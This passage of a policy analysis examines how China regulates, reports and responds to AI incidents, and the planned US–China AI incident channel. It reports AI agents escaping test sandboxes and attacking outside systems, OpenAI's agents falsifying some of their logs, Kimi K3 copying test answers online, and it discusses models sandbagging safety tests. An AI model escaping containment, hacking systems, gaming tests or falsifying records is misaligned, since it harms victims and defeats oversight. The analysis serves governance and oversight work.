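The policy lists "operational loss of control" among the risks. It tells developers to get better at noticing improper behavior by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering. It also says users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and should have the final say.

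Reuters describes these provisions as requirements. But *AI Agent Risk Prevention and Compliance in Light of the New Agent Rules*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, says the document is formally a policy, which is weaker than a regulation. The firm still advises companies to comply, because a company whose agent leaks personal data or makes an unauthorized payment may already be liable under existing laws. A company with poor logs may also be unable to prove who authorized the action. This liability could be as useful to investigators as a direct order to keep records.

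China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. Chinese national standards can be mandatory, recommended or for guidance only. Regulators could enforce the new standard, whereas the agent-identity standard that OhmyNews mentions, GB/Z 185-2026, is only guidance.

How much the standard helps will depend on its tests. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist at the safety company Fangcun AI, told Global Times that an agent can do harm at any point during a task, even if its final output looks fine. He wants outside monitoring while agents are running, as well as better training. A standard that only checked agents before launch would miss much of this harm, and so would the current approval process, which uses samples of questions and answers.

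### MIIT's safety benchmark

In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is under MIIT, began recruiting companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI. The center said that existing frameworks could not meet the complex needs of safety governance and that industry needed a standard testing platform.

The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment (whether a model's behavior fits human values), robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automatic stress tests with human review. Testers will also try to jailbreak the models. According to Chen, the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories.

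TC260's approval tests also cover 31 risks in five categories. If the center took its list from TC260, the benchmark will mostly give companies a better way to measure risks they already have to test for. Their results would be easier to compare, and the jailbreak tests would be an improvement on a fixed set of questions. But hacking, biological weapons and loss of control are not among the six areas. "Value alignment" could include deception or resistance to shutdown, depending on how the center defines it.

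MIIT may have other plans for addressing dangerous capabilities, since its institute CAICT also evaluates models. But the July project is a sign of what the ministry thinks most companies need first.

### What officials say about loss of control

Chinese officials spoke about loss of control more often and more specifically after the July attack. On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that get out of their sandboxes and attack real systems. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that two weeks later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control". He was responding to questions about warnings from American AI researchers, which President Trump had dismissed as a scam the day before.

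The security ministry has different priorities. In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin listed six risks from AI in a cyberspace journal. HK01's *State Security Minister Lists Six AI Risks* gives them in this order:

1. Hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to threaten China's political system
2. A new level of hacking ability, represented by the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber
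3. Leaks of secrets, partly through Chinese users of foreign AI products
4. Foreign monopolies and technology controls
5. Strain on the law and on social governance
6. Changes in warfare

Loss of control is not on the list. Chen wants a platform for supervising AI safety and better monitoring and early warning, and some of this capacity could also help with loss of control. But a platform designed to find political rumors would not be much use for finding an escaped AI agent.

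A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it medium to low because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in hacking.

In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*. The essay warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, said he had not seen such strong language about existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

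An essay in Qiushi makes it safer for officials to raise the subject and harder for them to dismiss it as a foreign concern. But this one does not give any agency a new task, and it may be aimed partly at other countries, since it is about global governance, where China wants more influence.

### The promise of faster legislation

On November 3, 2026, the NDRC said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

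China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025, when the leadership was focused on spreading AI through the economy. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a general commitment to monitor and assess AI risks. The November announcement suggests that legislation is a priority again, but it gives no date, and the result may not be a single law.

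The phrase "whole life cycle" could be important because the approval rules apply once a company offers a service to the public, whereas a life-cycle standard could start with training and internal testing, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. The announcement came from the planning agency, whose main job is economic growth. This may make the law easier to pass, but perhaps also weaker.

### Who does the technical work

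It is not publicly known how many people at the CAC or MIIT can evaluate a frontier model. The available evidence suggests that the regulators depend heavily on affiliated institutes, companies and outside experts. Research bodies and industry helped TC260 with the framework, and MIIT's center is recruiting both for its benchmark.

The CAC has technical staff of its own, some of them in its Data and Technology Support Center. Wang Zhiwei, a division head there, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. His comments appeared in a September report by the state broadcaster CCTV, republished by China National Radio. A regulator's own technical official has little reason to exaggerate such a gap, and testing safeguards is basic to judging a frontier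 model.

The report also quotes Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, on how evaluation is supposed to work: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. This saves work for a regulator that supervises many services, but the regulator still needs some officials who can tell when a company's or third party's results are wrong.

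CAICT warned in its *AI Safety Governance Research Report*, published in January 2026, that safety testing is getting harder, technical defenses are still exploratory, and traditional management methods do not fit AI well.

The Foreign Ministry depends even more on outsiders. It lacks the staff to assess a particular model itself, and its main source of expertise is Tsinghua's governance institute, led by Xue Lan. According to Asia Society, the technical institutes do not seem to have working links with the public-security ministry that would let them test models in classified conditions. Their testers also appear to work less closely with Chinese developers than CAISI's do with American ones.

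### Wide authority without a frontier evaluator

Asia Society's analysis concluded in June 2026 that many Chinese agencies have authority over AI but none is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. However, Chinese rules arguably already reach further than American ones. A Chinese company needs official approval before it offers an influential AI service to the public, while an American company only risks an export order or a private request from the White House. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can also rely on published rules and an established procedure.

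Chinese regulators have wide authority, but that does not mean their officials know what to look for. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox at the British AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited by Reuters. There is no public sign that a Chinese regulator had tested for this behavior. If the approval process for Moonshot's service followed the published tests, it would have covered thousands of questions and answers but not whether the model would try to escape a sandbox.

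The 2023 measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They would therefore not cover an internal model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, which the American executive order did not cover either. And because the measures apply to services, they do not cover copies of open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

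Developments since Asia Society published its analysis include the start of MIIT's benchmark, Framework 3.0 and the promise of faster legislation. None of these named an agency to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities or gave any agency the right to see the models before release. Wang Zhiwei's remarks in September suggest that the basic shortage remained.

China might be able to create such an evaluator if it wanted one. The CAC set up a national system for testing political content soon after chatbots arrived, with question banks, pass marks and provincial offices to check them. Testing for hacking ability is harder and requires specialists, isolated networks and much more computing power. But the Shanghai AI Laboratory already does it, and Chinese leaders have more freedom than American ones to assign that work to a regulator. So far, they have treated controlling information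 as more urgent.

The quickest remedy might be for the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission to instruct the CAC to consider dangerous-capability tests from the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT before it approves a service. The commission would then have to choose among the institutes, which the government avoided doing when it backed CnAISDA.

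## China's emergency-response system and AI incidents

A Chinese company that suffers a serious cyberattack must tell the government within four hours, and an operator of critical infrastructure must do so within one. China has no separate reporting rule for AI, so an AI incident would go through a system built for network failures, data leaks and natural disasters. That system can move quickly when an AI agent damages a network, but it may not be activated if a model misbehaves without damaging anything.

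### The reporting deadlines

The CAC issued its incident-reporting measures on September 11, 2025, and they took effect on November 1. Companies already had a legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents. *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (Huld, 2025) explains that the measures specify how quickly they must report and to whom. The measures apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, which includes AI developers.

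The deadlines, as set out in the CAC's published answers to reporters, depend on who suffers the incident:

| Who suffers the incident | First report | Next report, for the two highest grades |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | Within 1 hour, to the authority that protects its sector and to the police | Within 30 minutes, to the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security |
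| Central party or government body | Within 2 hours, to its own cybersecurity office | Within 1 hour, to the national CAC |
| Any other network operator | Within 4 hours, to the provincial CAC | Within 1 hour, to the national CAC |

News of a serious incident at an ordinary company should therefore reach Beijing within five hours, but it is less clear when the five hours begin. Huld counts from when the incident occurred, while the CAC's answers give no starting point. The starting point matters for AI agents because they can move through a network for days before anyone notices.

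The company grades the incident itself, using an annex to the measures. It has to report only the top three of the four grades. The thresholds include:

| Grade | Direct loss | People whose daily services suffer | People whose data leaks | Complete outage of critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely serious | Over RMB 100 million ($14 million) | Over 10 million | Over 100 million | Over 6 hours |
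| Serious | Over RMB 20 million ($2.8 million) | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | Over 1 hour |
| Relatively serious | Over RMB 5 million ($0.7 million) | Over 100,000 | Over 1 million | Over 10 minutes |
| Ordinary | Less | Fewer | Fewer | Shorter |

A company that does not yet know the cause of an incident can start by reporting the affected system, the harm and what it has done so far. It adds the cause and any clues about the attacker later. This sensibly addresses the concern that short deadlines leave no time for analysis. The company must also submit a full review within 30 days of resolving the incident.

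Fines range from RMB 50,000 to RMB 50 million ($7,000 to $7 million). The CAC can reduce or waive the punishment for a company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, does not seem to have changed this procedure. Zhang and colleagues describe its new language on AI but mention no new deadline for AI incidents.

### AI in the national emergency plan

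In February 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new national emergency plan, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full. The plan divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public-health events and threats to social order. Cybersecurity and data-security incidents count as accidents, along with factory explosions and nuclear accidents.

The plan mentions AI safety only once, at the end of a long list of things that authorities should monitor. It does not make an AI incident a type of emergency with its own lead agency. Zhang and colleagues read too much into this one mention when they conclude that China classifies AI incidents alongside natural disasters. Officials would have to treat an AI incident as another type of emergency. The CAC would coordinate the response to a cyberattack by an AI agent, and the National Health Commission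 would deal with an outbreak that someone caused with a model's help.

Some of the plan's general provisions would suit an AI emergency. It defines emergencies to include events that may cause serious harm, as well as those that already have. Officials must immediately report anything that could grow into a serious emergency, whatever its current grade, and they are to raise the response level decisively for improbable but extreme events. An escaped AI agent that had not yet done much damage could qualify, if the official who received the report understood why it was dangerous.

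Under the plan, provincial leaders normally command the response to a serious emergency. If the emergency is too big for them to handle, the national leadership can set up a headquarters with members from the party, the government and the armed forces. The US government has no comparable arrangement for an AI emergency.

The closest thing to an emergency plan specifically for AI is a guide that TC260 adopted on September 15, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, such as data leaks and cyberattacks. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide grades incidents partly by the importance of the affected service and the size of the losses. It covers AI-generated cyberattacks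 and tampered models, and it recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

The guide is voluntary. TC260 wrote it for companies that offer generative AI services, so it is poorly suited to a model that a laboratory uses only internally. TC260 took the ten categories from the same general cybersecurity standard that the CAC used for its grades.

China may introduce further emergency-response measures for AI. Its new five-year plan calls for safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response throughout an AI system's life cycle, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

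### Who would act

CNCERT/CC, the national computer-emergency center, would probably be among the first to know of an AI incident. It hosts the website and email address that accompany the CAC's reporting hotline, 12387, which the public can also use. The center issues public warnings as well.

The police receive reports about critical infrastructure and suspected crimes. MIIT runs a national vulnerability database and has its own emergency plan for data-security incidents in the industries it supervises. That plan covers illegally obtained data, which would probably include stolen model weights. Local governments handle the early response.

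These bodies have already dealt with one AI agent, though not in a full emergency. OpenClaw, open-source agent software created by an Austrian programmer, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. On March 10, CNCERT/CC warned that its default security settings were "extremely fragile", as Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*. An attacker could take full control of the agent. CNCERT/CC also warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and delete important emails or business data.

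MIIT's database followed on March 11 with "six dos and six don'ts" for users, including installing official updates, keeping the agent off the open internet and giving it as few permissions as possible (Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026)). That week the central government also warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. On March 13 a center under the Ministry of Public Security warned about the growing number of installations that anyone on the internet could reach (Zhao (2026), in *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*).

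Three national bodies issued warnings within four days, and their advice was specific enough to use. But Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) reported that major Chinese cloud companies were already offering OpenClaw with one click, and that several local governments had announced financial incentives for projects based on it. Central agencies were therefore trying to restrain the use of software that local officials were encouraging. Private users could also ignore the advice.

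OpenClaw's main weaknesses, such as excessive permissions and exposed connections, were ones that cybersecurity staff know how to recognize. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether the same agencies could diagnose a frontier model that was working against its developer.

### A hypothetical break-in

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing is testing an unreleased model. One of its agents escapes the test environment, breaks into a software company in Guangdong and copies private code. The company notices at 9 a.m. on a Monday. If the clock starts then, the deadlines depend on the victim and the damage:

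| Victim and direct loss | First report due | National CAC must know by |
|---|---|---|
| Software company, RMB 3 million | None required | No deadline |
| Software company, RMB 8 million | 1 p.m., to the Guangdong CAC | No deadline |
| Software company, RMB 25 million | 1 p.m., to the Guangdong CAC | 2 p.m. |
| Power company's critical system, RMB 25 million | 10 a.m., to the sector's authority and the police | 10:30 a.m. |

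The July attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents copied private code, might have belonged in the top row. The four-hour deadline would have applied only if the losses passed RMB 5 million or officials decided that the code was "important data". California's rule, which has a much longer deadline, also did not cover the attack, for much the same reason.

The software company would still have to report a suspected crime to the police. But the incident would look like an ordinary hack, and the company probably would not know that an AI agent was responsible.

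The laboratory's own duty to report is harder to determine. If the agent had taken over some of the laboratory's machines on its way out, as OpenAI's agents did, the laboratory would have had an incident of its own. If the agent only used a connection that someone had left open, the laboratory could argue that nothing had happened to its network. If it did report, the two reports would go to different provincial offices, but both answer to the national CAC, which could connect them. In the American case, the equivalent reports would have gone to the FBI and to California. China's advantage depends on the incident's grade, though, because a provincial office has no deadline for passing on a "relatively serious" incident.

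CNCERT/CC or the police could probably trace the intrusion to the laboratory's servers. To find out why the agent did it, they would need the laboratory's logs and people who could interpret them. Commanders can appoint expert groups under the national plan, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory or MIIT's institute CAICT could supply the experts. There is no public evidence of a standing arrangement to call them in. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies should be able to turn to pre-vetted experts, which would save time during an incident.

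Then someone has to stop the agent. The CAC's approval power does not help, because this model is not a public service. China's data laws let authorities suspend a company's operations as a penalty for breaking the rules, but that would be slow and the penalty might not apply. Police could presumably act as part of a criminal investigation.

The laboratory would almost certainly stop the test if the CAC telephoned, because it needs the CAC's approval for its products. This informal power to stop a test is probably stronger in China than in the United States. The CAC would find it harder to identify which laboratory to call than to get the laboratory to stop.

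### When a model misbehaves without a breach

Under the measures, an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and that has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. DLA Piper (2025) lists the possible causes, which include human action, cyberattacks, and defects in software or hardware. A misbehaving model could easily count as defective software. The difficulty is the requirement of harm to a network or its data. Several of the most worrying kinds of AI behavior would not meet it:

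- A model deliberately does badly on a safety test because it recognizes the test.
- A model gives someone useful advice on making a biological weapon.
- An agent gets out of its test environment but leaves other systems alone.

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 did the last of these in a test that became public on August 6, 2026. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the American company Frontier Security ran the test and made the finding. It had built the test environment with the UK AI Security Institute's software and had left internet access open by mistake. Kimi K3 detected the connection, found the test answers online and copied them instead of solving the problem. Some reports, including a Reuters article carried by NDTV, attributed the environment to the institute instead.

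Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said Kimi K3's lack of safeguards made it a "very good hacking model" (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026). The escape is weak evidence for this because it required almost no hacking, but it shows that the model will take an improper shortcut when one is available. Frontier expected other models with similar access to do the same, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*.

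The British institute did test Kimi K3's hacking ability, together with CAISI, and they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, two weeks before Frontier's announcement. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and the designers had built in a route for the attacker. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on the 41 Chrome flaws that CAISI had used to test GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so about half the time.

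Kimi K3 was therefore much worse at hacking than the best models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. An attacker can break into a small, badly protected company with a weaker model.

Chinese officials have not publicly reacted to the Kimi K3 finding. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters, according to Outlook India. Wang Lihong's September 1 warning fits the American incidents better than Moonshot's, and Framework 3.0 does not mention any company.

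The reporting measures did not require Moonshot to report anything, because a foreign company had run the test and no network was harmed. Moonshot would probably have had no duty to report the same behavior in its own tests either. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results.

They propose that China require frontier developers to adopt safety policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and specify what the company will do when a model crosses one. A developer would then have a reason to alert the government before an incident occurred. They also want dedicated channels between developers and the authorities. Together, the policies and channels would fill much of the gap in the reporting measures if the thresholds covered a model's behavior as well as its capabilities.

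### Containing an open-weight model

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release its weights by July 27. For those 11 days, the company could have stopped every copy by shutting down its own service. The British and American governments published their assessment four days before the planned release. There is no public sign that a Chinese agency used the same period to decide whether to allow the release, although the Chinese government was the only one that could easily have delayed it.

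Once the weights were out, Chinese authorities would have to focus on the computers running copies of the model. Many users rent computing power from a few large cloud companies, over which the government has considerable influence in China. It could ask these companies to remove a dangerous model from their catalogs and look for customers who were running it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that computing providers should watch for AI systems that copy themselves without permission, and should cut off the machines such systems need to spread.

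This would work much better against an escaped agent that depended on rented computers than against a criminal with private ones. It would not reach copies abroad, so China would need help from foreign governments and cloud companies, even if a Chinese company had made the model.

The remaining defense is to fix the systems an attacker might target. The OpenClaw warnings are a useful model because CNCERT/CC and MIIT can tell many organizations what to fix within a day or two. They may not have long to prepare for each new level of hacking ability. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute expects today's most advanced hacking abilities to become available in open-weight models without the same safeguards.

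### Fast command and slow bad news

Once a report reaches the national leadership, China can probably respond faster than the United States. It has a hierarchy for emergencies, a lead agency for cyber incidents, and companies that are used to obeying the government. A central decision also applies in every province, while American states and federal agencies may disagree about how to respond.

The leadership depends on people lower down to report bad news, and some of them have reasons not to. The national plan holds local party and government leaders responsible for how they handle emergencies, and a local official who has subsidized an AI company also has an interest in its success. The plan forbids officials to delay, falsify or conceal reports, or to obstruct urgent ones, so its drafters evidently considered this a real danger. No concealed AI incident has come to light in China, but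 that does not show that none has occurred.

Companies face a similar choice about whether to report incidents. Huld warns that a report can lead to an investigation of other possible violations, as happened to the fashion company Dior. The CAC gives companies a reason to report by promising leniency if they took "reasonable" precautions, but these are hard to define for frontier AI, and a company cannot be sure beforehand that officials will be satisfied. The review after an incident must also cover who was responsible, whereas Zhang and colleagues recommend reviews that do not assign blame.

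The public may learn little about an AI incident, despite some disclosure requirements. When a leak of personal data could cause harm, the company must tell the people affected, and the national plan normally requires a first press conference within 24 hours of a major emergency. In a national emergency, however, the Central Propaganda Department may organize the announcements with the lead agency. For a cyber incident, that agency would be the CAC, whose director is also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department, so the same official could be responsible for both ending the incident and deciding how much of it to disclose.

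Secrecy can be justified during an attack because details may help the attacker, but it does more harm afterward. TC260 was able to draw on published reports of escaped models when it wrote Framework 3.0. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar incident and only the CAC received the incident review, other developers might repeat the mistake.

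## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other about AI incidents. By early December, neither government had announced who would answer it or what would count as an incident. The two governments had tried talks on AI once before, under President Biden, but those lapsed after one meeting.

### Geneva and Lima

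Biden and Xi authorized the first talks at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. The Chinese Foreign Ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania. According to Asia Society, neither government assigned the talks to its arms-control officials.

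In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four participants described the meeting as a disappointment. The Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic concern and quickly turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, thinks Beijing tends to suspect that any American proposal to limit a technology is a trap.

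In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries until 2026, and it was a statement of principle that created no office or procedure.

Asia Society blames the lapse of the Geneva channel mainly on staffing. Generalist diplomats and White House aides ran it, and when they left, no technical agency had a reason to continue. Sullivan instead blames the incoming Trump team, which he says wasn't interested when he urged it to pick up the dialogue. He has a motive to blame his successors, but the timing supports his account. The US government became interested again within weeks of the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026, although its agencies were hardly better staffed than before.

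### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and their governments described the results differently each time.

| Meeting | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No formal statement on an AI dialogue | The leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | A "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
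| Shenzhen, November | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | Both sides should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

Just before the May summit, a senior US official said the White House wanted a communication channel but had not decided what form it should take. On May 19, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two countries had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Asia Society took Washington's silence as a sign that the US was less ready than China.

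On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China's commerce ministry counts this meeting as the first AI dialogue and places it under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). This arrangement puts two officials with direct access to their presidents in charge of the dialogue, but it also ties AI safety to a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027.

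The leaders approved the dialogue and the channel later that week. The September texts are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing replied only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). The lack of a definition of "incident" probably matters more than the difference in wording.

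In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He had earlier suggested discussing how to respond to uncontrollable agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from spreading to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

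Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing protested. Trump and Xi still met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

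If Bessent is right, the understanding goes well beyond Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The article also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Both governments have confirmed only the general principle of human control.

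The two governments also want different things from the talks. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called in October for "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). Beijing also wants the United Nations to be the main forum. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). An incident line could work without settling this dispute. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that such a line requires the two sides only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first.

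### The November talks and the G20

The September agreement called for another exchange in November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had set it for November 27 and were still working out the agenda and participants. On November 24, Caixin described it as upcoming. By December 5, neither government had publicly confirmed that it took place. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting.

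The G20 summit in Miami is due to take place on December 14 and 15. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend and that they would meet there, according to the Russian news report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026). They could use the meeting to name the offices at each end of the incident channel.

### What counts as an incident

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo would expect a notification when an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical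 or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The OpenAI agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, because the direct effects were minor. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings and many more alerts. Sun wants the two governments to agree on classes of incident, which would let them use both thresholds, with a routine notice for an intrusion and an urgent call for serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would add a third level for incidents affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, which would quickly go to the two leaders.

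Bessent has described each side alerting the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In July, however, Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The victim's government may therefore need to call first and ask whether the other side's models are involved.

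Triolo thinks both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The United States has no such federal rule, and China's rule applies only when an incident damages a network or its data. Without better domestic reporting, an official who receives a call about an incident may know less about it than the caller does.

### Who could answer

Besides a definition and a threshold, the channel needs a desk staffed at all hours, specialists who can check an alert, and an official with authority to reply. No single institution in either country can supply all three.

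| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Political lead | Treasury, under Bessent | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Diplomacy | State Department, including its arms-control bureau | Foreign Ministry |
| Round-the-clock desk | CISA or the NSA | CNCERT/CC, under the CAC |
| Technical checks | CAISI; Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT or other members of CnAISDA |
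| Route to the president | Bessent or the National Cyber Director | He, or Cai Qi through the cyberspace commission |

Neither government has announced its choices for the channel, so these are only candidates. Bessent is the lead US official on relations with China, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little technical experience with AI. He Lifeng runs the trade talks for China and has influence in its planning agency. China's foreign and commerce ministries usually negotiate for it, but they cannot direct the security agencies that would have to investigate an incident.

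CAISI and CnAISDA are the most obvious match for a technical channel, because each is its country's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. But CnAISDA is a network rather than a single agency like CAISI, so an American specialist with an urgent question would first have to know which member to call.

CAISI also looks for backdoors in Chinese models, so Chinese officials may regard a technical question from it as intelligence gathering. Similarly, when Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to assess its safety, American officials can easily take this as a request for the technology itself.

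Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a smaller, more powerful group of CnAISDA's members. It would also see the presence of Zeng Yi, the director of Beijing-AISI, as a sign of how China intends to approach the talks. Concordia AI already connects many of the specialists informally, but none of them can speak for the Chinese government.

CISA and CNCERT/CC look like a better match for a first alert. Both handle cyber emergencies, and neither would need to understand a model fully to pass on a server address. CAISI and the Chinese laboratories could join later to help investigate why the agents acted as they did. The companies would also need access to the channel, because they hold the logs. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the lack of private-sector involvement is one of the plan's main gaps.

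### Agents in a foreign power grid

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. Suppose an American company is testing a new model and its agents escape into a Chinese power company's network and cause a blackout of just over an hour. The power company discovers the intrusion at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday in December. Under China's reporting rules, the news should reach the national CAC by 10:30 a.m., which is 9:30 p.m. on Monday in Washington.

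If CNCERT/CC traced the intruders to rented computers in the United States, Chinese officials would have reasons to suspect a state attack. The NSA hacks foreign networks, and Beijing already sees American AI companies as increasingly tied to the national-security agencies. If the channel worked, someone would call Washington before anyone decided to retaliate.

The American official who answers Beijing's call may not know what happened. OpenAI took until July 20 to link its agents to an attack that began on July 11. A quick denial would be risky because the official would first have to find out whether an American agency was responsible. CAISI could not answer that question. The NSA could answer for its own operations, but Beijing would have little reason to believe it. A better first reply would be to say that Washington is checking and give a time for the next call.

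Beijing would then want answers to three questions:

| Question | What Washington could provide | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agents are they? | The company's name and server addresses | The company may not yet know |
| Did anyone order this? | The agents' instructions, logs and written reasoning | Logs can reveal secret hacking methods, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs |
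| Is it over? | A halt to the test, plus lists of stolen passwords and affected machines | A copy may still be running elsewhere |

Even complete logs would not prove innocence, since a government could disguise a deliberate attack as a runaway test. Stopping the agents quickly and helping the power company remove them would be more convincing, because Chinese engineers could check the results on their own machines. The US government has no clear legal power to order the company running the agents to stop them, so it would depend on that company's cooperation.

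If a Chinese laboratory's AI agents entered an American water utility's systems, the utility might report the intrusion late or not at all. The CAC could probably get the laboratory to stop, but US officials would find the Chinese explanation hard to accept. In September, three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of copying American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

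An open-weight Chinese model would make this harder still. The person running it could be in any country, and Beijing might truthfully say it did not know who was responsible. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, and both versions of this example would require sharing a lot of that information.

### Whether anyone picks up

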